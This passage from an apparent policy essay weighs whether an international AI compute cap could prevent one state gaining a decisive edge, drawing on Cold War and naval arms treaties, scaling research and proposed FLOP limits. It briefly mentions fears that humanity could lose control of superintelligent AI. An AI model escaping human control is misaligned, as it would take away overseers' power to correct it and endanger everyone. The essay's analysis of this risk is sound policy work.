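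A floor is also easier for a state to protect alone. The United States did not need Soviet permission to keep submarines at sea, and it could add warheads if it became worried. A state that relies on a ceiling has to trust its rival's restraint, or its own ability to detect a violation in time. Cheating could also do more harm under a ceiling. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 extra missiles in 1972, the United States could still have destroyed it. But a state that hid enough compute to train one model above an AI ceiling might gain the advantage the treaty was meant to prevent.

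The two agreements of 1972 worked together, because the ABM Treaty's limit on missile defences protected each side's ability to retaliate. The compute proposal has partly the same purpose, since a low enough cap would also protect that ability. Nuclear weapons would then continue to provide a minimum of security, although they would help much less against economic pressure.

### A ratio that seemed decisive

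The Washington Naval Treaty (*Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922) limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies of the time regarded as the main measure of sea power. Article IV allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 tons (60% of the American or British limit), and France and Italy 175,000 tons each.

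The treaty also limited each ship to 35,000 tons, as the copy at ibiblio shows. In a compute treaty, the limit on total tonnage would correspond to a stock cap and the limit on each ship to a training cap. If every ship were the maximum size, the United States could have 15 capital ships and Japan nine. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the ratio as 15 to 10, but Japan's total tonnage was too small for a tenth ship of that size.

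The treaty allowed battleships of up to 35,000 tons, which were among the most powerful weapons in the world, so nobody could have argued that the permitted level was harmless. Japan had other reasons for signing. Its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the treaty would also make the American fleet smaller. The naval officer Isoroku Yamamoto later defended the ratio on similar grounds. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, he thought Japan could not win a building race against American industry, and called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

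Japan also obtained a limit on bases. In Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty (text held by the National Library of New Zealand), the United States, Britain and Japan promised to leave fortifications and naval bases as they were in specified territories, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. An American fleet would therefore have had to cross most of the Pacific without a strong base near Japan. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the article made Japan the dominant military power in the western Pacific.

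#### The seventy percent line

Many Japanese naval officers believed that 60% of American naval strength was too little and 70% was enough. Their planners had concluded before the First World War that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender to win. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's at the 70% ratio, which was below that threshold, and 67% stronger at the 60% ratio, which was above it.

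The disputed ten percentage points came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Delegates at the conference bargained over individual ships. Naval Gazing (2018) describes how Japan won the right to keep one new battleship, the *Mutsu*. In return, the Americans completed two more ships and the British gained the right to build two.

The limit on bases could have made up the difference between 60% and 70%. If the long voyage to Japan reduced the American fleet's fighting strength by a fifth, its 15 ships would have been worth 12 against Japan's nine. That ratio, 1.33, was safe by the Japanese navy's rule. Katō Tomosaburō could therefore accept 60% without abandoning the reasoning behind 70%. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji, continued to oppose the 60% ratio after the treaty came into force.

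Governments argued over unequal limits again whenever they negotiated. The 1930 London treaty allowed Japan close to 70% of American tonnage across the smaller classes of warship, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. Japanese naval leaders accused the government of endangering the country, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, later that year. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. It soon began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

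The 70% doctrine made compromise harder because it turned a small difference in tonnage into a question of national survival. But it doesn't fully explain why Japan left the treaty system. At the final talks in London, Japan demanded equality and walked out in January 1936 when it didn't get it. A navy that only wanted the minimum it thought it needed for defense would have asked for 70%. Status presumably mattered too. By then, Japan had also occupied Manchuria, officers who opposed the treaties had gained influence, and the United States had decided to build up to its full treaty allowance.

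A low ceiling might help in a dispute like this, since the smaller state can argue that no particular ratio is a matter of survival. But the argument works only if the state's military leaders believe it. Japan's civilian government never persuaded the navy that 60% was safe, even with the limit on bases.

### What governments counted

All three treaties limited large objects, and the choice of object mattered as much as the number allowed. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could detect silos and submarines under construction but not the number of warheads on each missile. Limiting launchers made the agreement possible, but it left out the warheads that Jackson and Nitze worried about.

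Naval negotiators had an easier job than AI negotiators would, because nobody could build a battleship in secret. They defined a new capital ship as a warship over 10,000 tons or with guns over 8 inches (the National Library of New Zealand copy includes the tonnage rule). Navies then competed to build cruisers just below both limits. A training cap might similarly lead each country to run many models slightly below the permitted size.

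The ABM Treaty limited interceptors, launchers and large radars. The radars were among the slowest parts of a nationwide defence to build, so a country that wanted to break out of the treaty would have had to start on them years in advance, giving its rival time to notice. In a compute treaty, new chip factories and power plants might be slow and visible enough to give similar warning, although they would give none about chips that a country already had.

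#### Who set the line

In 1972, the superpowers agreed on a number of interceptors that both regarded as safe, and they had a joint commission to discuss disputes. But once new systems appeared, they no longer agreed on what counted as a strategic defence. SALT I did not need a shared threshold, because each government could decide for itself how much was enough. Kissinger and Nitze could therefore disagree without ending the agreement.

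The Japanese navy also decided for itself that it needed a 70% ratio, but it could not secure that ratio alone, because the ratio depended on what other countries built. The compute proposal would face a harder version of this problem. Each government would make its own estimate of the decisive level of compute, and would need the other to accept a cap below that estimate.

#### How technology moved the line

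Missiles with several warheads arrived at about the same time as the 1972 agreements. They made 100 interceptors even less useful, which helped the ABM Treaty by widening the gap between permitted defences and dangerous ones, but they also undermined SALT I by making launcher counts misleading.

Aircraft carriers overtook the battleship within two decades. The Washington treaty limited Japan to 60% of American tonnage in carriers as well as battleships, but the argument over whether Japan should have 70% had grown out of plans for a battle between lines of heavy guns. The two fleets fought at Midway in 1942 with carrier aircraft, and the ratio their navies had argued over for years had fairly little to do with how they fought.

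### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Interceptors and battleships have almost no civilian use. When the United States closed its missile defence site, it gave up a weak defence and saved money. A country that leaves AI chips unused gives up research, medicine and economic growth. The country with the smaller quota in a compute treaty would therefore give up more than any country with the smaller quota did under these treaties, even if the ceiling made both countries perfectly safe.

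The older weapons also changed slowly once governments had counted them. A country could modernise a missile or a ship, but a large improvement usually needed new hardware or flight tests that others could watch. AI developers can get more capability from the same chips by improving their training methods, which rivals may not see. They can also leave a capability untested, which would bring back the disagreement over whether "demonstrated" performance should count.

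States would have much less time to respond to a breach of a compute cap than to a breach of missile defence limits. According to the State Department estimate, the Soviet Union could have had the first sites of a new missile defence working about a year after starting construction, but widespread deployment might have taken five years or more. In the previous section's example, a state with five million legal H100s could exceed the training cap tenfold in 20 days.

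Above all, the superpowers had a very large margin. Suppose 2,000 American warheads had survived a Soviet first strike, and 400 were enough to destroy the Soviet Union. Even if every interceptor had worked perfectly, the Soviets would have needed 1,600 of them to reduce the retaliation to 400 warheads, or 16 times as many as the treaty allowed. Governments could make this calculation because they knew roughly what a warhead and an interceptor could do. To make a similar calculation for AI, they would have to predict what a model trained with a given amount of compute could do to another country.

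## Whether a compute figure can mark the decisive level in advance

The third premise is that governments can locate the decisive level in advance and express it as a limit on compute. To do this, they would have to predict what a model trained with a given number of FLOP could do, and then whether a state with that model could gain a decisive edge over a rival without it. The premise fails if either prediction is badly wrong.

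### What training compute predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in a large body of text. Researchers measure its error on text it hasn't seen, which they call loss. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, and a simple formula describes the relationship well:

L = E + a / C^b

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. If b is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above E. Developers estimate E, a and b from cheap runs with small models, so they can predict the loss of a very expensive model fairly accurately before they train it.

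But governments worry about a rival's AI because of particular skills, such as finding flaws in software, and skills follow loss much less reliably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. A sudden rise is the worst case for a treaty because tests on smaller models don't predict it.

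The pattern can also change with the details of the experiment. Two studies trained models on the same text and tested them on the same common-sense questions, but performance followed a clean trend in one and went up and down in the other. Lourie and colleagues accept that better ways of measuring skills might solve some of these problems.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that two models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same capabilities, even if nobody could have predicted them. This would be less useful for a treaty than for a single company, because American and Chinese developers train on different data, so equal loss wouldn't show that their models were equally capable.

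*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how good a model can get with a given amount of compute once developers have finished refining it, which is almost exactly what a negotiator would want to know. It uses results from about 7,000 models to estimate, for each amount of compute, the score that 98% of models fail to beat. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

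On four of the six tests, the scores estimated from older models still held for newer ones, with an error below two percentage points. In mathematics, newer models kept getting better results from the same compute. Refinement after the main training run also made a large difference in mathematics but very little on tests of knowledge.

A training cap might put a fairly stable limit on a model's factual knowledge, but a much less stable one on its reasoning ability. Planning a cyberattack or designing a weapon is probably more like doing mathematics than recalling facts. A treaty also has to allow for the best model anyone could build, and the estimated score is set so that about 2% of models score above it.

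### Predictions that fell behind

Forecasters can avoid some of the trouble with forecasting individual skills by combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Even on this scale, a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Developers had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and no one could have estimated from earlier data how much they would help. Ho and colleagues also found that progress was nearly twice as fast from around April 2024. They are cautious about this finding because their method for detecting such changes gave false alarms 38% of the time on simulated data.

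Longer-range forecasts have moved much further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a prominent model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that originally put the median date for human-level AI at around 2050. Critics later argued that she had underestimated improvements in training methods, and her more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete without help. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Over two years, the first rate would make the tasks eight times longer and the second about 34 times longer. Two new models, Claude Mythos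 Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

A developer with full access to its own model can also struggle to tell whether the model has reached a defined capability level. OpenAI's written definition of "Critical" cyber capability covers AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, after several days of new test results, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. After 25 more days of testing, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the definition, which no earlier model had done.

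OpenAI had the definition, the model and its own experts to help it make its judgement. Governments choosing a training cap would have to make the same judgement about models that nobody had trained. Tests can identify a level of capability after someone reaches it, but the treaty has to stop both states before they reach the decisive level.

In all of these examples, AI advanced faster than people expected. That isn't enough to predict how the next forecast will err, since progress could slow. But it suggests that a government should not put much weight on a forecast that the decisive level is several years away.

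### The limits people have proposed

Several groups have nevertheless published figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify a limit on training compute: *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a draft agreement on superintelligence by Aaron Scher and colleagues.

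The last column of the table shows how long 200,000 H100s, about as many chips as xAI's Colossus had, would take to reach each ban at 40% of full speed.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Time to reach the ban (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3.5 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 35 hours |
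| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 145 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 145 days |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they use, so hardware gives the best rough guide to the largest runs. Colossus could have delivered about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The two lower limits would have ruled out almost all of that, while a ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed it.

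Training runs might soon reach the higher limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would go from 7 × 10^26 FLOP to more than 10^27 within three months. However, Epoch AI thinks training compute has grown much more slowly over the past year, even though capabilities kept improving.

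Miotti and Aguirre also limit how fast a system may compute. Miotti's limit of 10^19 operations a second corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips would need almost eight years to reach the banned total of 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit is much stricter than the ban. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a system at that limit could reach the same total in about 290 days, also at 40% of full speed.

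Most earlier proposals set lower figures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP at which international rules would begin. Miotti co-wrote the proposal with the lowest figure, which is a million times below the ban in *A Narrow Path*, but the two figures have different purposes. Domestic laws have used higher figures for lighter duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and a 2023 American executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26.

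None of these proposals gives negotiators a figure for the decisive level. They aim to prevent catastrophes, including humans losing control of AI. Even if they are all right about the level at which such catastrophes become likely, it could be well above or below the level at which one state could dominate another.

### How a fixed limit ages

Even if a training cap were set at the correct compute figure, leaving it unchanged would permit more capable AI each year, because better data and training methods steadily reduce the compute a developer needs for a given capability. OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b as it had used for GPT-3 several years earlier, but Epoch AI reports that the newer model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge.

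If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a cap of C permits capabilities that initially required C × r^t. After ln(100)/ln(r) years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore permits what initially required 10^26 FLOP. Researchers disagree widely about the value of r, so the length of this period is uncertain.

The lowest of the main estimates comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and put r at about 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues later put it at 6, using their combined capability scale. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) traces how quickly the least compute used to reach each capability level fell among models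 from 2023 to 2025.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Range given | Years until a 10^24 cap permits what once took 10^26 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 (1.1 to 11) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.6 (1.2 to never) |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI, author's overall expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |
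| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | none given | 1.1 |

The Epoch AI article's author worked on the 3-fold estimate and now prefers 10-fold, though he suggests, jokingly, that his answer could change from day to day. MIRI's 60-fold figure depends on how its author weighted the capability levels. The median across levels was 16-fold.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls can be absurd when they rest on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

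#### Whether the past rate would continue under a cap

A treaty would change the conditions behind these estimates. Some of the largest savings come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation can help a developer match the larger model but not surpass it. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers could still distil much larger models from before the treaty. They might match those models within a year or two and then improve more slowly. This slowdown would be reassuring only if the decisive level were well above the best AI at the start of the treaty.

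The compute saved by better algorithms may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the saving is about 6-fold for training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold for runs of 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. That is 2.2-fold a year at that scale, so a hundredfold saving would take almost six years. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving over a decade might be only 20-fold. If this is right, algorithmic progress adds to what can be done under a cap more slowly when the cap is lower.

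The same research attributes 72% of the progress (measured on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that changes that help equally at every scale contributed only about a 2.6-fold gain in 11 years. A training cap might therefore hold for years and then fail abruptly when someone finds another advance like the Transformer. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolated from much smaller ones. The experiments also did not test improvements in data or in later training.

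#### Compute after the main training run

After a model's main training run, developers refine it in a stage called post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training techniques usually improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and that early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to roughly ten times the compute on science and mathematics tests. With a tenfold gain, a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would perform like an older one trained with 10^25. Of the four proposals in the earlier table, only the draft by Scher and colleagues gives a figure for post-training, 10^23 FLOP.

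A model can also give better answers if its operator uses more compute to run it, because it can then reason for longer or try many solutions and pick the best. A training cap does not limit this, so the state with more chips could get better work from an identical model. That state could either run seven times as many copies as its rival or give each copy much more time to reason.

A stock cap limits this spending, but it also becomes less restrictive over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to run a model of a given capability by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. At the central rate, the same chips could run about 33 times as many equally capable copies after three years. Both states would benefit, so the ratio between them would stay the same, but each would have a far larger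 AI workforce than the negotiators had in mind.

#### Lowering the limit to keep up

Governments could respond by lowering the cap. Under Miotti's early proposal, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Annual meetings might be tolerable if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year. If it fell 60-fold a year, they would be far too infrequent, because the cap would permit twice as much effective compute after two months.

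Each reduction in the cap makes cheating easier to hide. Suppose governments start with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and want to hold the capability ceiling steady for three years, while the compute needed to reach it falls 6-fold a year. The cap would then have to fall 216-fold, to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A hundred H100s could perform that much computation in 32 hours. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that many fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. They think satellites can reliably spot facilities with about 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

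They are more optimistic about tracking new chips from the few factories that make them, and this tracking would still work at a lower cap. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips a state hid before the treaty began. But a government that expected the cap to fall would know that even a small hidden stock would become more useful every year.

### From capability to strategic effect

Even if negotiators could predict exactly how a model trained at the cap would perform on every test, they would still need to know what a state could do to its rival with that model, which no test measures.

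Existing tests are poor evidence even for simpler claims. Scholefield and colleagues note that slightly rewording a question can change a model's results considerably, and that AISI does not think its tests can certify a model as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a poor result is more informative than a good one, because a model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a novice build a biological weapon, while one that answers them well might still be no help in a laboratory.

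Righetti suggests a more convincing test, a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon with AI. It is hard to think of an equivalent test for a decisive edge, because nobody can run a controlled trial of whether one nuclear power can disarm another.

#### Secret defences

The effect of a cyberattack depends on the defences it meets, and states keep their most important defences secret. Suppose an attacker has to disable ten separate command systems to prevent retaliation, and its chance of success is the same for each. If that chance is 99%, the attacker disables all ten about 90% of the time. If it is 90%, the attacker succeeds about 35% of the time, and if it is 70%, about 3%.

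Tests on practice networks might show that a model succeeds nine times in ten, but not whether the rival's real systems are slightly easier or much harder to break into. That difference would decide whether the attack was worth trying. The defending government knows more about its own systems, but it doesn't know which flaws its rival has found. If the two governments shared enough information to settle the question, they would also reveal how to attack each other.

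#### Adoption and response

A model gets the same test score whether it is connected to ten drones or ten million. Its military value depends on how quickly the armed forces buy equipment, change their procedures and learn to trust it. An AI that could run weapons factories adds nothing to a country's strength until the factories exist. The decisive level therefore depends partly on each country's institutions, which could change during a treaty even if compute did not.

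The rival will also respond. If it repairs its software or builds more missiles, the model becomes less dangerous, even though the model's test score stays the same. The decisive level therefore depends on what both states do, and a test of one model can't measure that. War games might help governments study these responses, but the players would have to assume most of what they wanted to find out about the AI.

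Capability tests can still help rule out danger. If a model can't find flaws in even poorly protected software, its owner probably can't use it to disable a well-defended command network. Governments could use results like that to justify a low ceiling, provided the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. As the ceiling rises, models begin to pass the tests, and the results become much less useful for judging whether the models are dangerous.

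#### Military AI that needs little compute

Training compute may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, criticise American policy for assuming that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the compute used to build it. They argue that small, specialised systems often matter more in war than large language models.

Their main example is Ukraine, whose military has deployed models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on processors with about a fourteenth of the power of Nvidia's H200, a leading data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie also describe a Chinese dataset for training AI to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. In their view, an AI system matters strategically if it lets a military destroy expensive equipment cheaply. A drone costing thousands of dollars can destroy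 a vehicle costing millions, and the AI that guides the drone needs very little compute.

These examples show that a training cap would leave a great deal of military AI untouched, but not that AI below the cap could be decisive. Ukraine's small models are useful but haven't let it impose its will on Russia. The proposal can allow better drones, just as the ABM Treaty allowed better missiles, as long as neither state can use them to overpower the other.

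The objection is stronger for a narrow system that directly threatens a deterrent, such as a submarine detector. Its sensors and data could matter more than its chips, and a training cap low enough to stop it would probably stop much ordinary scientific computing too. AI that automates research in many fields probably needs very large training runs, at least for now. A training cap could therefore restrict some routes to a decisive edge much more than others. Gupta and Reddie don't claim that compute is irrelevant.

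Gupta and Reddie would rather test systems directly on dangerous tasks, such as writing working exploits and recognising targets through damaged sensors, and adjust the compute limits as the results change. This would reveal some small but dangerous systems that a FLOP count misses. But the tests would measure how well AI performs a task, so governments would still have to guess what that performance would achieve against a prepared enemy.

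Gupta and Reddie also warn that a compute limit is politically fragile when nobody has defined the harm it is supposed to prevent. In January 2025, the American government issued rules that limited exports of AI chips and models to most of the world. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy, and in December it approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers. They argue that officials could reverse course so easily because they had never specified what evidence would justify the limits. A treaty with a cap of 10^25 FLOP could have the same weakness. If one government later asked for 10^26 to help its industry, the other would have no agreed test to show that the higher figure was dangerous.

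## How disagreement over the level brings the fear back

If no test can show where the decisive level lies, each government has to judge for itself how likely the treaty's ceiling is to be too high. The fourth premise is that both governments will believe the ceiling is safe and will stay safe. But a government can reject a smaller quota even if it thinks the ceiling is probably low enough.

### The arithmetic of a small doubt

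Suppose a treaty would bring the weaker state benefits worth 5, such as the money it saves on an AI race. If the ceiling turns out to be above the decisive level, the stronger state uses its larger quota to gain a decisive edge, and the weaker state loses 100. Assume for now that the weaker state would be safe without a treaty. If it puts the probability of a ceiling that is too high at p, the treaty is worth

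5 − 100p

This comes to 4 if p is 1%, 0 if p is 5%, and −3 if p is 8%. The weaker state therefore refuses once p passes 5%, so at 8% it refuses even though it is more than 90% sure that the ceiling is safe.

The stronger state might estimate p at 1%. By that estimate, it has offered its rival a deal worth 4, so it could easily take the refusal for stubbornness or a bid for more compute. Talks can fail this way even if both governments are honest and reason well.

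Doubt about whether the ceiling is safe also makes the compute ratio matter again. A larger quota mostly means more money if the ceiling is safe, but if it isn't, the weaker state's loss probably depends on how far behind it is. The losses in this table are invented. Equal quotas still carry some risk because one state may have better training methods.

| Compute ratio | Loss if the ceiling is too high | Weaker state refuses if p is above |
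|---|---|---|
| 7.2 to 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 3 to 1 | 50 | 10% |
| 1 to 1 | 20 | 25% |

A state that puts p at 8% rejects the 7.2-to-1 treaty but signs the 3-to-1 treaty, because more equal quotas protect it against a mistake about the ceiling. The stronger state thinks such a mistake very unlikely, so it sees little reason to accept more equal quotas.

### Why the estimates may stay apart

The United States and China would not have the same evidence or trust each other's reasoning, so they would be less likely to reach similar estimates.

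#### Secret evidence

Suppose both governments start with p at 2%. China then holds a secret exercise in which an AI model that the treaty allows breaks into one of China's own command networks. If this result is five times as likely when the ceiling is too high as when it is safe, the odds rise from 1:49 to 5:49. China's estimate of p rises to about 9%, which gives it good reason to refuse.

China can't show Washington the result without revealing the flaw in its network. It can say only that it has alarming evidence, but a government that just wanted more compute would say the same. If American officials expect to hear this claim whether or not it is true, they learn nothing from it and stay at 2%.

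Outside experts can't settle the matter either. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive, but he accepts that American officials may have intelligence assessments the public can't see.

#### Planning for the worst

Military planners tend to ask what a rival could do rather than what it will probably do. If analysts' estimates of p range from 1% to 10%, with a best guess of 3%, a government that uses 3% will sign, while one that uses 10% will refuse. It makes sense to take a small chance of disaster seriously, but the formula already does this by multiplying p by 100, so a planner who also picks the highest estimate counts the danger twice.

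Chinese planners would worry most about a ceiling that is too high, while American planners might worry most about a Chinese breakout with hidden chips. A large legal lead would then seem to the Americans like a sensible precaution. Caution could therefore lead China to demand more equal quotas and the United States to refuse them. In the dispute over theater missile defences, Russia likewise judged American systems by what they might do in a war, while Washington wanted to judge them by their tests.

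### Which ceiling each state would argue for

Governments may also misstate their estimates to get a better deal. The state with more compute might plausibly argue for a high ceiling and its rival for a low one if both expect the lead to grow, but not if they expect it to shrink.

| State | What it expects without a cap | Ceiling it prefers | What it has reason to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | Its lead will grow | High or none | The decisive level is far off |
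| More compute | Its rival will catch up | Low, with the present ratio | The decisive level is close |
| Less compute | It will fall further behind | Low | The decisive level is close |
| Less compute | It will catch up | High or none | The decisive level is far off |

A leader that expects its rival to catch up would like to freeze the competition while it is ahead, but a follower that expects to catch up would want it to continue.

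It is not obvious which rows describe the United States and China. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind, so it gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. The second reason seems to depend on the first, since a cap that China obeyed would slow China too, and a freeze would leave it with about a seventh of American compute.

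Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks instead that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If so, Beijing has reason to avoid a low cap. If Washington also expects its lead to grow, both governments could reject a cap because each expects its relative position to improve, although at least one of them would be wrong.

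Graylin writes that the loudest supporters of the idea that AI will be decisive are AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government funding. *2028* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, says that the main Chinese sources calling export controls futile seem to be officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence American policy. A government that knows a source has a motive to mislead will discount its claims, and may therefore ignore a true warning.

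A negotiator could learn about the weaker state's motives by offering it a choice between a lower ceiling and a more equal ratio. A state that mainly fears for its security should find either helpful, while a state that wants compute for its industries, or recognition as an equal, will care only about the ratio. But a state that understood the test could pretend to be satisfied by a lower ceiling and ask for a more equal ratio later.

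### Three views of advanced AI

Much of the disagreement over the decisive level comes from different beliefs about what advanced AI will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinion into three doctrines, though it notes that many experts hedge between them. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose power. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work humans do now, but not to produce weapons that let one state prevail over the rest.

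These beliefs have very different implications for a treaty:

| Doctrine | Value of a low cap | Importance of the compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | High for the likely loser of a race, negative for the likely winner | High, although even a small lead may be enough |
| Extinction | High for both states | Low |
| Replacement | Low or negative for both states | Mainly economic |

#### A lead could be decisive

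Supporters of the dominance doctrine usually expect AI to take over AI research and speed it up. According to *The three main doctrines*, even a small lead at that point is enough to make the gap permanent.

If that is right, equal quotas provide less insurance than the invented losses above suggest. A state with 1.5 times its rival's compute might be almost as likely to win as one with seven times as much. The weaker state would have to insist above all on a low ceiling, but the stronger state would give up its best chance of winning by accepting one.

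Anthropic makes a milder argument for staying ahead. It estimates that the United States and its allies could gain a 12-to-24-month lead in AI capability by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, restricted Chinese access to foreign data centres, and kept Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety checks.

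It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but argues that they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. None of its three main recommendations would limit American compute, and the first would widen the compute ratio. Anthropic would presumably gain from some of these policies, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Arguments like this make the fourth premise harder to satisfy, whether or not they are correct. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead provides "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The White House has also spoken openly of American dominance in AI. If an American negotiator said a seven-to-one ratio was harmless, Chinese officials could ask why so many influential Americans wanted to increase it.

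Dodge and Hochberg go further and reject any treaty. They think the United States would obey it and China would not, so they want Washington to deny China chips, software and talent while developing AI as fast as possible. Their article also objects that counting and capping suits weapons better than a general-purpose technology, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. A footnote credits the section containing this argument largely to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The objection is a good one against limits on particular uses of AI, but it is less convincing against limits on chips, since the export controls they recommend would also require governments to know where chips go.

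#### The builder is in danger too

People who hold the extinction doctrine mostly agree with the dominance camp about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone could control the result. If nobody could, a larger quota would not be worth having, and both states would have the same reason to want a low cap. The state with less compute might still object to the ratio, but its reason would be that a rival with more chips could cause a disaster sooner, not that the rival could win.

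People who accept this danger haven't always held back. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement, quoted in *The three main doctrines*, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Their companies have kept building more powerful models. People in a race may think both that the danger is real and that they would handle it better than their competitors.

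#### No finish line

Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that AI progress has no finish line and that rivals will copy any breakthrough. He points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He puts the present gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, even though the United States tightened its chip controls in the meantime. Anthropic puts the gap at "at least several months". If analysts can't agree on the present gap between models they can test, they are unlikely to agree on how large a future gap would be decisive.

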